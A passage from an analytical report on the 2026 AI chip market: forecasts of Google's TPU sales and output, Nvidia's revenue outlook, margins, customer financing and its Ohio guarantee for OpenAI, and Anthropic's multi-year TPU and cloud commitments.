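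Luria also said the 20% share depended on Alphabet making a serious effort to sell, a condition it has since met.

### Forecasts of sales

Estimates of Google's revenue from selling TPUs rose quickly. On 1 December 2025 the Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak still treated outside sales as a possible extra, estimating that every 500,000 TPUs sold to other companies' data centers could add about $13 billion, or almost 3%, to Alphabet's 2027 revenue. The brokerage Citizens later expected TPU sales to bring in $25 billion in 2027, according to AllMind's *Citizens reiterates Alphabet stock rating on TPU chip sales outlook*. By October 2026 the investment bank Evercore ISI expected three times as much, as EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026) reports.

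| Forecaster | Date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Earlier in 2026 | $3 billion | $25 billion | |
| Morgan Stanley | 24 August 2026 | | $84 billion | $108 billion |
| Evercore ISI | October 2026 | | $75 billion | $113 billion |
| Unnamed analyst, in Parekh | 29 October 2026 | | | $138 billion |
| Unnamed institution, in 金融界 | 9 November 2026 | $12 billion | | Over $135 billion |

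The two highest figures for 2028 are so close, and appeared so soon after one another, that they could be versions of the same forecast. Morgan Stanley's is the easiest to check, because Nowak gave his assumptions. His forecast starts with sales of 0.3 gigawatts in late 2026 and rises to 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, at $27 billion per gigawatt:

3.2 × $27 billion = $86 billion

4.2 × $27 billion = $113 billion

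These are slightly above his published totals, probably because of rounding. Until August he had assumed $20 billion per gigawatt, which would bring in $64 billion from the same 3.2 gigawatts. About a quarter of the 2027 forecast therefore depends on the higher price. He also raised the gross margin from 20% to 30%, which together with the higher price doubled the gross profit on each gigawatt, from $4 billion to $8.1 billion.

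A potential order for about a million TPUs persuaded Morgan Stanley. The order would be worth roughly $35 billion, or $35,000 per chip, compared with the $26,000 implied by the December estimate. One very large order is decent evidence of what a buyer short of computing power will pay in 2026, but weaker evidence of the price in 2028, when Nvidia, Amazon and others will be selling newer chips.

To reach Nowak's total for 2027, Google would have to deliver systems at more than five times the pace he expects for late 2026. It has the demand, since it told investors in October that customers had already contracted for every TPU available. Its sales are limited by how many TPUs it can get made and how many it is willing to sell, because it can't use a chip it sells for Gemini or rent it out.

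For the 2028 forecasts to come true, Google would also need orders that it didn't have in the summer of 2026. Alphabet said in its second-quarter results that it expected the vast majority of revenue from its agreements to sell TPU systems to arrive in 2027. Anthropic may spend up to $150 billion on TPUs between 2028 and 2031, but it isn't obliged to, and part of that could be rental, which most of these forecasts exclude. Spread evenly over four years, the full amount would be about $38 billion a year, little more than a quarter of $138 billion.

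There is also a risk that the whole industry spends less than expected. Singh estimates that opposition to data centers could cut 5% to 7%, or $70 billion to $98 billion, from the $1.4 trillion that technology companies expect to spend through 2027.

Sales of $108 billion to $138 billion would give Google 22% to 28% of TechInsights' $500 billion market in 2028, a little more than Luria's 20%. The true share would probably be lower, because TechInsights counts processors and accelerator cards, while Google sells whole systems with networking, storage and software. Kurian stressed in October that customers get "much more than just a chip", Haranas reports. TechInsights also made its forecast in January, before most of the year's largest orders, so the market may be bigger than it predicted.

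### Forecasts of how many chips Google will build

In December 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast to about 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, from 3 million and 3.2 million. It did so after its analyst Charlie Chan checked with suppliers in Asia, according to GuruFocus. By August 2026 the brokerage GF Securities expected 4.5 million in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027, Duprey reports, which would require Google to almost double its output in a year.

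Fubon Research said in late July 2026 that its checks pointed to Google planning 12 to 15 million TPUs in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Fubon expects Nvidia to supply 12.4 million data center GPUs that year. Google's total would be slightly below Nvidia's at the low end of that range and above it at the high end.

Google could ship more chips than Nvidia and still have lower chip sales by value. One accelerator can contain several times as much silicon as another, and unit counts depend partly on convention. TPU 8i Max, for example, puts two 8i chips in one package, which could count as one unit or two. TechInsights expects the accelerator market to grow by 35% a year in value but only 18% in volume, so the average price would rise by about 14% a year.

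Google would also keep most of these TPUs rather than sell them. At $35,000 each, 12 to 15 million TPUs would cost $420 billion to $525 billion, roughly the entire market that TechInsights forecasts for 2028. The sales forecasts for that year, $108 billion to $138 billion, amount to only 3 to 4 million TPUs at that price. Other companies would buy between a fifth and a third of the chips, and fewer if the 2028 generation costs more. Google would use the rest itself or rent them out, so they would add far more to its share of computing capacity than to its share of chip sales.

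Fubon's forecast depends above all on manufacturing. Fubon expects the next TPU, v9, to combine four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) in each accelerator, so Google's need for production capacity would more than double between 2027 and 2028. Fubon thinks TSMC couldn't meet that need alone and calls supply from Intel "a must by 2028". The forecast also depends on Google finishing v9 on time.

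Even if all of this happened, Nvidia might still sell everything it could make. Its GPUs are sold out, and Tom's Hardware points out that both companies could ship more chips while demand keeps growing. Tom's Hardware sees a bigger threat to Nvidia in the software that runs on TPUs, which could become a real alternative to CUDA, than in the number of TPUs.

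## The view that Nvidia will keep its dominance

On 26 August, four months after Google announced TPU 8, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028 (NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Analysts had expected 44%, according to Fortune (2026). Even 44% growth would have brought revenue to about $570 billion, more than two and a half times the fiscal 2026 total, so these analysts weren't expecting TPUs to shrink Nvidia's sales either.

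### More demand than Nvidia can meet

Kress said that supply, not demand, determined the 70% growth outlook. Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. Zeus Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that management raised the outlook to about 75% in November.

The unmet demand would exceed every forecast of Google's TPU sales for 2027. Nvidia took in $294 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will come to about $410 billion, which gives these totals for fiscal 2028:

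With 75% growth: $410 billion × 1.75 = $717 billion

With 100% growth: $410 billion × 2 = $820 billion

Nvidia would then miss out on about $100 billion of business. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell $84 billion of TPU systems in 2027. In principle, Google could sell all of them to customers Nvidia couldn't supply, in which case Nvidia would lose no business.

The gap between demand and supply may be smaller than it looks, because buyers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, or ask several suppliers for the same capacity. Google and Nvidia also depend on TSMC and largely on the same memory makers, so making TPUs can reduce the number of GPUs produced even if Nvidia loses no customers to Google.

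### Huang's answers on TPUs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, defended the company against the TPU at length in *Jensen Huang*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 15 April, a week before the launch. Patel pointed out that Google and Anthropic had trained Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the three best models, on TPUs.

Huang replied that Nvidia's chips do much more than a TPU, including molecular simulation, fluid dynamics and data processing. Patel objected that Nvidia earns its money from AI, not from those uses, and that AI consists mostly of the matrix multiplication for which Google designed the TPU. Huang answered that the methods around the multiplication keep changing. He estimated that better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year, and said that larger gains come from new algorithms, which researchers can try more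 easily on a freely programmable chip. He credited this flexibility with much of a fiftyfold gain in energy efficiency between Hopper and Blackwell, two successive generations of Nvidia chips.

One of his examples was the mixture-of-experts model, but Google designed TPU 8i's network around that kind of model. Designers can adapt a specialized chip to an algorithm once the algorithm is well established. The GPU's flexibility is most useful when a method becomes popular after they have finished the specialized chip.

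Huang also argued that Nvidia's GPUs are widely available. A young AI company often doesn't know which cloud it will end up using, but every large cloud has Nvidia GPUs, and many companies have them on their own premises. Software written for them can run on several hundred million chips. In May he called Nvidia "the only platform that runs in every cloud", according to TelecomTV's *Nvidia announces financial results for first quarter fiscal 2027*. TPUs are still far less widely available, though Oracle's plan to rent them out from 2027 would put them in a second large cloud.

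Patel then asked why Anthropic had just agreed to take several gigawatts of TPUs. "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend," Huang said, and he attributed all growth in TPUs and in Amazon's Trainium chips to that one customer. He said Anthropic had needed billions of dollars from a supplier in its early years. Google and Amazon invested, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Nvidia couldn't do the same, and Huang said he had failed to see that venture capitalists wouldn't provide that much money.

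This plausibly explains how Anthropic came to use TPUs, but it explains less well why the company ordered so many more once it could raise money elsewhere. The reports in October that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs make Anthropic look less unusual. But Anthropic has also turned to Nvidia. In May, Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Nvidia would help expand Anthropic's computing capacity through Amazon, Microsoft and other clouds.

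Huang also doubted that custom chips save much money. He put Nvidia's margin at about 70% and the margin on custom chips, which goes to design partners such as Broadcom, at 65%. A chip that costs $30 to make would sell for $100 at a 70% margin and $86 at 65%, a saving of only 14%. If Google then added the 30% margin that Morgan Stanley assumes on TPU systems, the price would reach $122. Yet the analyst Mandeep Singh estimates that TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs. Both men can be right only if a TPU is much cheaper to make than a comparable GPU. If it isn't, Broadcom probably earns well under 65% on TPUs.

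### Customers who don't design chips

In August, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in AI developers that were designing their own chips. Huang replied that many of those chips only do inference for a single cloud or service. He expected the developers to need capacity worldwide, often in data centers that other companies had built and filled with Nvidia systems.

He also stressed the buyers outside the largest clouds: neoclouds, governments, startups and ordinary companies. He said these customers "don't buy custom chips" and need someone to supply a complete system. Kress reported that data center revenue from them rose 138% from a year earlier to $40 billion, out of a quarterly total of $89 billion. The other $49 billion came from hyperscalers.

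The split is an imperfect measure of Nvidia's independence from the hyperscalers, because some neoclouds buy Nvidia systems and rent them to hyperscalers that are short of capacity. Nvidia also seems to have changed which customers it counts as hyperscalers. In May it reported first-quarter revenue of $38 billion from hyperscalers and $37 billion from everyone else. The growth rates Kress gave in August imply about $43 billion and $32 billion for the same quarter.

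### Whole racks and yearly replacements

Nvidia combines 72 GPUs with its own processors, links and network equipment in each rack. As it has added parts, its potential revenue from a gigawatt of data center capacity has risen from $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion, so Nvidia could now receive two thirds of it.

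He argued that a buyer investing that much needs a system that will stay useful whatever models come next. The same racks can prepare data, train a model, refine it and serve it to users. Older Nvidia chips have held their value. Kress said in May that the rental price of the H100, a Hopper chip, had risen 20% since the start of the year. But rents for any working accelerator are likely to rise in a shortage, so the increase is weaker evidence of lasting usefulness than it would be in a normal market.

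Nvidia offers racks of its Groq-based chips to customers who will pay more for faster answers, but Huang expected most data centers to use only Vera Rubin.

Huang told Patel that customers could count on a better Nvidia system every year: Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. He called Nvidia the only company to keep up this pace, though Google has announced a new TPU generation every year since 2023. Nvidia has a clearer lead in delivery. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. That is more than any forecast of Google's TPU sales for all of 2026. Kerravala adds that hyperscalers got the new racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

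Nvidia reserves parts years ahead. Its supply and capacity commitments stood at $279 billion in August, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and some of its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

### The trillion-dollar outlook

Nvidia's best-known forecast is $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin systems. In May, Kress described this as revenue "we foresee from 2025 through calendar 2027", so it covers three years and includes sales that Nvidia had yet to make. It grew out of a forecast from November 2025, when she expected half a trillion dollars by the end of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

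On the August call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calculated that growth of 70% would put sales roughly $200 billion above the $1 trillion. Huang didn't dispute the calculation, but neither he nor Kress gave a new total for Blackwell and Rubin. Some of the extra revenue will come from other products, such as processors sold separately, and from price increases due in early 2027.

Nvidia's revenue was $216 billion in fiscal 2026, and the estimates above are $410 billion for fiscal 2027 and $717 billion for fiscal 2028. The total, about $1.34 trillion, is a rough update of the November outlook and includes gaming cards and everything else the company sells. The outlook therefore rose substantially in the same months that Google was signing up TPU customers.

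### OpenAI's 12 gigawatts

OpenAI may spend $600 billion on Nvidia's systems through 2030, according to NVIDIA's 17 August post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Baxtel's *Nvidia to Back 4.25GW OpenAI Data Center in Ohio* attributes the post's contents to Huang. The post puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, which could grow to 16 if Nvidia extends its support for a data center site in Ohio beyond an initial 4.25 gigawatts.

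Nvidia didn't make clear which of the two levels the $600 billion refers to. At Vera Rubin's $40 billion per gigawatt, the totals would be:

12 × $40 billion = $480 billion

16 × $40 billion = $640 billion

The larger total is closer to $600 billion, and DataCenterNews also takes that figure to mean 16 gigawatts. But Huang expects later systems to bring in more per gigawatt, and at $50 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would be enough. Nvidia calls the $600 billion an "opportunity", and some of the 12 gigawatts are only planned, so Michael Parekh's newsletter overstated it by describing the full sum as a commitment to spend.

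OpenAI (2026) says it has secured about 8 gigawatts at the Ohio site and expects construction to continue until 2032, so some of that capacity may arrive too late to count toward the 2030 total. Nvidia is also guaranteeing up to $105 billion for the site, and *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) raises the possibility that this creates artificial demand. Still, even the lower total of $480 billion is more than Nvidia is likely to earn from all its customers in fiscal 2027. OpenAI can buy TPUs and deploy its own chip while remaining one of Nvidia's largest sources of revenue.

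### Google as Nvidia's customer

Kress said in May that Google will expand the range of Nvidia chips it rents out to include Blackwell GPUs that protect confidential data. Google's Vera Rubin service, A5X, can connect up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs across several sites.

The A5X design can support up to 960,000 GPUs, but Kress didn't say how many Google had ordered. In the August post, Nvidia estimated that 1.5 million GPUs and the equipment around them would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At that rate, a full A5X system would bring in $96 billion to $128 billion.

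Google's purchases of Nvidia GPUs are good evidence of what its cloud customers want. Google has limited space and power, and would presumably prefer to use them for its own chips. It buys Nvidia's because many customers have software that runs on GPUs and would move to another cloud if Google offered only TPUs. The shortage of TPUs may also be part of the reason.

But Google trained Gemini 3 on TPUs, so its GPU purchases don't show that it considers GPUs better for its own work. Nvidia could also lose share while Google buys more GPUs every year, if Google adds TPUs even faster. The same could happen at Amazon, which makes Trainium chips but agreed in August to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

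### Analysts who expected Nvidia to hold its position

Around the TPU 8 launch, GO Markets saw software as Nvidia's main protection. On 19 November, Kerravala argued more broadly that Nvidia's strength lay in the systems, software and supply chain built up around its chips. A rival with a faster chip would still have to match all of these.

Kerravala regarded Huang's departure as the first real test of this view. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Kress became interim chief executive. Five days later she reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. The quarter had ended before Huang left, so Kerravala gave more weight to the higher outlook for the coming year. He was convinced that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans, but thought it had not yet shown who would decide what came next.

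Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, says Nvidia also benefits because developers design models to suit the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek sized the experts in its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on TPUs, according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. As long as most developers work on Nvidia's chips, many new models will run best on them. But this could also help Google, because a developer with a million TPUs has a strong reason to design its next model for them.

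### Rising sales and a falling share

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia's share was growing, but gave no figure. When an analyst asked in August about Nvidia's share of inference, he again gave no figure. Rising sales don't prove that its share is growing. Suppose Nvidia's revenue rises from $410 billion to $717 billion, while Google's TPU sales rise from $12 billion in 2026, the highest forecast, to Morgan Stanley's forecast of $84 billion in 2027. Nvidia would add $307 billion in yearly sales, more than four times Google's gain, but its share of the combined total would fall from 97% to just under 90%.

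Hyperscalers' spending plans offer some support for the view that Nvidia's share will remain stable. Kress expected capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers to rise about 63%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. If Nvidia's sales grow by 75%, they will more than keep pace with its biggest customers' budgets.

But much of that growth could come from selling more equipment per gigawatt. Vera Rubin brings in up to 60% more revenue per gigawatt than Blackwell. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell one year and only Vera Rubin the next, its revenue could grow 75% with as little as 9% more gigawatts (1.75 ÷ 1.6 = 1.09). The actual change will be more gradual, so gigawatts should grow faster than that, but still much more slowly than revenue. Rivals could then equip a growing share of the world's new data centers while Nvidia reported record sales. Nvidia's share of computing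 capacity might fall less, since each gigawatt of Vera Rubin provides far more computing capacity than a gigawatt of Blackwell.

The shortage protects Nvidia, Google and Amazon for now, because each can sell nearly everything it makes. Kress expects supply to hold back Nvidia's sales at least until January 2028. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, since manufacturers expand once they are sure of demand. If he is right, buyers will have a real choice between GPUs and TPUs by about 2029. By then, developers who moved their software to TPUs because they couldn't get enough GPUs will have done most of the work of switching.

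## The view that Nvidia will lose bargaining power before it loses share

Large customers may be able to use TPUs to get better terms from Nvidia while still buying its GPUs. Competition would then affect Nvidia's prices, profit margins and financing of customers first, and its market share later, if at all. SemiAnalysis made this case in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), published that November, five months before Google announced TPU 8. SemiAnalysis argued that AI developers can lower the cost of their GPUs by buying TPUs, or just by threatening to.

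### How the threat works

Suppose Nvidia charges $100 for a GPU, a TPU that can do the same work costs $70, and moving the software adds $10 per chip. Switching would then cost the buyer $80 per chip. If Nvidia lowers its price to just under $80, it keeps the order and its market share, but the buyer saves about $20 per chip because it could have switched to TPUs.

A buyer's threat to switch to TPUs only works if Nvidia believes it, so the buyer needs engineers who can move its models, and Google needs TPUs to sell. Nvidia also has to care about losing the order. In a shortage it may not, because another customer will pay the full $100. Nvidia might still make concessions to keep a leading AI developer from moving its software to TPUs.

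Nvidia's contract terms can change faster than its market share because customers can renegotiate a contract in months, while moving models to other hardware can take years. But share could fall first during a shortage, when companies that can't get enough GPUs may also buy TPUs. Nvidia would then lose share of computing capacity without having cut its prices.

### OpenAI's 30% saving

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before it deployed any TPUs. They thought Nvidia was protecting its position at the leading developers "by offering equity investment rather than cutting prices", because price cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm investors. The Decoder instead described the saving as a discount that OpenAI negotiated by threatening to switch to TPUs or other alternatives.

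The 30% comes from SemiAnalysis's model of total cost of ownership, which covers what a company pays to buy and run its systems. The model apparently counts Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount on the systems, so the figure isn't taken from an invoice.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In autumn 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That would have equaled 40% of the price of a gigawatt of Blackwell systems ($25 billion) or 25% of the price of a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems ($40 billion). SemiAnalysis may have used different numbers.

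An investment is worth less to OpenAI than a price cut of the same size, because OpenAI has to give up shares for it. If Nvidia pays what the shares are worth, and OpenAI could have sold them to someone else on the same terms, OpenAI still pays full price for the GPUs. The discount is whatever Nvidia overpays for the shares, plus the benefit of getting more money, or getting it sooner, than other investors would have offered. The 30% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measured discount.

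It's also unclear how much of OpenAI's saving came from TPUs. The timing is consistent with TPUs having helped. Parekh recalls that OpenAI began renting them through Google Cloud in mid-2025, that a new Nvidia deal followed, and that OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. But OpenAI also reached chip deals with AMD and Broadcom that autumn, and those talks could have given it the same leverage.

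The alternative has become more credible since then. SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood on inference and found up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, both Blackwell GPUs. In late October 2026, OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy TPUs, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*, notes that the report relied on one unnamed person. If the report is right, Nvidia's money didn't keep OpenAI away from TPUs for good.

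### What has happened to Nvidia's margins

An ordinary price cut would lower Nvidia's gross margin. Take, again for illustration, a chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100:

At full price: ($100 − $25) ÷ $100 = 75%

With a 30% discount: ($70 − $25) ÷ $70 = 64%

The gross profit on each chip falls from $75 to $45, so Nvidia would have to sell two thirds more chips to earn the same amount.

Nothing like this has happened to Nvidia as a whole. The table shows its gross margins under standard US accounting rules, from Nvidia (2026) and NVIDIA. The full-year results imply the figure for January 2026.

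| Quarter ended | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | about 75% |
| April 2026 | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 74.8% |

The April quarter ended four days after the TPU 8 launch, so only the last two rows can reflect the launch. Nvidia had forecast a 74.0% margin for the October quarter and exceeded it. Together with the price increases due in early 2027, these margins are strong evidence that Nvidia hasn't had to cut prices broadly.

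A discount to a single customer would be much harder to detect in Nvidia's gross margin. If OpenAI accounted for 10% of Nvidia's sales at full prices, a 30% discount for OpenAI alone would lower the margin from 75% to 74.2%. At 20% of sales, the margin would be 73.4%. Cheaper components or a more profitable mix of products could easily offset a change of that size. If the concession takes the form of an investment, as SemiAnalysis believes, it normally doesn't affect gross margin, because Nvidia records the shares as an asset and the chips at full price.

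Buyers can also bargain for more time to pay. Nvidia reported that customers owed it $40.7 billion at the end of April and $63.1 billion at the end of July. That is an increase from about 45 days of sales to about 60. Easier payment terms could explain the increase, but so could a rush of deliveries in the last weeks of the quarter, and one quarter of data is not enough to tell which.

### Investments in AI developers

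Nvidia's investments have grown far faster than its sales. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, quotes Kress as saying the investments were aimed at AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

If all of that $42.4 billion were a refund to customers, Nvidia's revenue for the six months would drop from $177.8 billion to $135.4 billion, and its gross margin from 75% to 67%. The true effect must be much smaller, since some of the companies aren't customers and Nvidia got shares for its money.

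Those shares have done well so far. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion in gains on its equity holdings in the same six months, whereas an investor who overpays would normally expect losses. This is only weak evidence against a hidden discount, because the prices of AI companies were rising generally and Nvidia's backing may have raised the value of the companies it invested in.

Nvidia's deal with Anthropic fits the bargaining argument better than most. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which adopted Nvidia systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt. The OpenAI plan also had Nvidia investing $10 billion per gigawatt. But with Anthropic, Nvidia took business from Google and Amazon, so if the investment was a concession, it increased Nvidia's share.

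Patel and colleagues also think Nvidia's investments discourage smaller cloud companies from using other chips. They list seven neoclouds that Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave and Lambda, and describe TPUs and AMD's GPUs as off limits to them. These companies depend on Nvidia for both capital and early supplies of its newest systems, so it is hard to say which matters more.

### The $105 billion guarantee in Ohio

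Nvidia's largest financial commitment to a single customer's project is its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, the PORTS-Pike campus. The developer SB Energy will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it will provide credit support for the land, power supply and buildings needed for the first 4.25 of the planned 8 gigawatts. It will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, Nvidia will be the site's only supplier of AI computing equipment, "subject to limited exceptions", in Kress's words.

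Nvidia's support is a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if a property is worth less than an agreed amount. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stresses that it covers the data centers' value, not OpenAI's rent. It also covers construction, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. Nvidia could therefore lose a great deal if OpenAI left and nobody else wanted the site.

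The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee, and it may never pay anything. The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers become ready for use, beginning in fiscal 2029 (which starts in early 2028), and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Kress added in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

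A guarantee is still worth something to OpenAI, because lenders charge less when a rich company shares the risk. If it cut the interest rate on $105 billion of borrowing by two percentage points and SB Energy passed the saving on in the rent, OpenAI would save $2.1 billion a year. Replacing the site's $150 billion to $200 billion of Nvidia equipment every five years would cost OpenAI $30 billion to $40 billion a year, so the guarantee would be worth a 5% to 7% discount on that equipment. The two-point cut is an assumption, but even a much larger saving would be a small fraction of $105 billion.

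The negotiations did not entirely favor OpenAI. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion. If that covered the full 8 gigawatts, most of the reduction came from backing only the first part of the site, but the support per gigawatt also fell by about a fifth. OpenAI also gave up the right to fill the campus with TPUs or its own chips. *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) treats the deal as an exchange, which seems a fair description.

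### Faster purchases or a hidden discount

Kress offers another explanation for the financing. Peddie reports that Nvidia argues many AI developers and cloud companies are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings can support. They can pay for GPUs but can't borrow enough to secure a building with power. If so, Nvidia's help lets them buy sooner, still at full price.

Such help addresses a real problem. Patel and colleagues point out that a GPU cluster has a useful life of four or five years, while a data center lease usually runs for 15 or more. A landlord needs about eight years to recover the cost of the building and may doubt that a young company will still be paying rent by then. Before Nvidia's Ohio deal, Google had promised to step in if Fluidstack, a neocloud that hosts TPUs, couldn't pay its data center rent. SemiAnalysis had seen no earlier deal of this kind among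 neoclouds. Nvidia may therefore be both removing an obstacle to building data centers and matching a competitor's terms.

The shortage complicates Kress's explanation, because financing can't do much to raise Nvidia's total sales while supply limits them. It can determine which customers get the chips and secure sites for later. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio should come online by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The shortage may be easing by then, which is when the exclusive lease would be most valuable to Nvidia.

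Financing and discounts can look alike from outside. A carmaker that lends at market rates helps people buy sooner, while one that lends at zero interest has cut its price. To tell which Nvidia is offering, an analyst would need to know what it gets in return for the risk it takes. If it buys shares at the same price as independent investors in the same funding round and charges a normal fee for its guarantees, it is speeding up purchases. If it pays more for the shares or guarantees debts without a fee, part of the support is a discount. US accounting rules require a company that overpays for a customer's shares to deduct the excess from its revenue, but the fair value of a private company's shares is hard to establish.

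Contract prices would be even better evidence. If this view is right, a developer with a serious offer of TPUs should pay less for the same Nvidia system, after financing and volume discounts, than an equally large buyer with no alternative. Knowing which customers Nvidia supports would also help. Its guarantees for other AI cloud companies expose it to at most $3.5 billion, a thirtieth of the Ohio maximum. Nvidia may be saving its best terms for the customer most able to leave, or there may be no other project as large.

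In August Nvidia also announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The financing will support Kress's account if those investors lend at their own risk, but it will look more like a price cut if Nvidia has to promise to cover their losses.

Nvidia's gross margin will be a better measure of its bargaining power once supply catches up with demand. If the margin is still about 75% when customers can get all the GPUs and TPUs they want, and Nvidia isn't making ever larger investments and guarantees to sustain it, the threat of switching to TPUs will have gained customers little.

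## Which AI developers are buying TPUs, and how firm the commitments are

Buyers can more credibly threaten to switch from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs when other large buyers have already ordered TPUs. When Google announced TPU 8 on 22 April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer outside Google that had publicly committed to gigawatts of TPU capacity. It has since disclosed the main terms of its contracts because it went public in November. OpenAI rents TPUs and reportedly plans to buy some. The evidence of commitments from Meta and Apple is weaker.

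### Anthropic's orders before and after the launch

Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google, for up to a million chips, was due to bring roughly one gigawatt of TPU capacity online in 2026. On 6 April 2026, sixteen days before the TPU 8 launch, Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs from 2027, which it called its largest computing commitment so far. In a securities filing, Broadcom put the new capacity at roughly 3.5 gigawatts on top of the October gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Neither company named a chip, but capacity starting in 2027 will presumably be TPU 8 or later.

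The order then seems to have grown. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, put it at five gigawatts in a statement on Anthropic's next funding round, in May and June. Anthropic may have ordered more, or the figure may include capacity that comes directly from Google.

A figure in gigawatts doesn't show what Anthropic must pay if it needs less capacity. Investors had to wait for that information until 26 October, when Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed amended versions on 2 and 10 November.

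### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year. If it spends less, it owes Google the difference (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic can end the agreement only if Google seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the first version of the S-1. It rose by almost $7 billion in a week, probably because the two companies were still amending their March agreement in October.

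Only part of this money will go to TPUs, because the agreement covers hosting in Google's cloud, which also sells storage, networking and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic hasn't published the split. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its suppliers' filings and found that Alphabet didn't name Anthropic in any of its 2026 filings. The figure therefore comes only from Anthropic, but it's still good evidence because a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus.

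Anthropic also leases equipment for data centers that partners build and run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. She doesn't say which chips this pays for, but they are very probably TPUs supplied through Broadcom:

- The rent comes to $25 billion a year, or 39% of Broadcom's revenue of about $64 billion in fiscal 2025. Cape Fear Advisors also put Anthropic's yearly commitment to Broadcom at 39% of Broadcom's revenue.
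- At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $27 billion per gigawatt of TPU systems, $125.2 billion would buy about 4.6 gigawatts, close to the five that Anthropic has ordered.

If this is right, the gigawatts in the spring announcements and the rent in the S-1 mostly measure the same order, so adding them together would double-count most of it.

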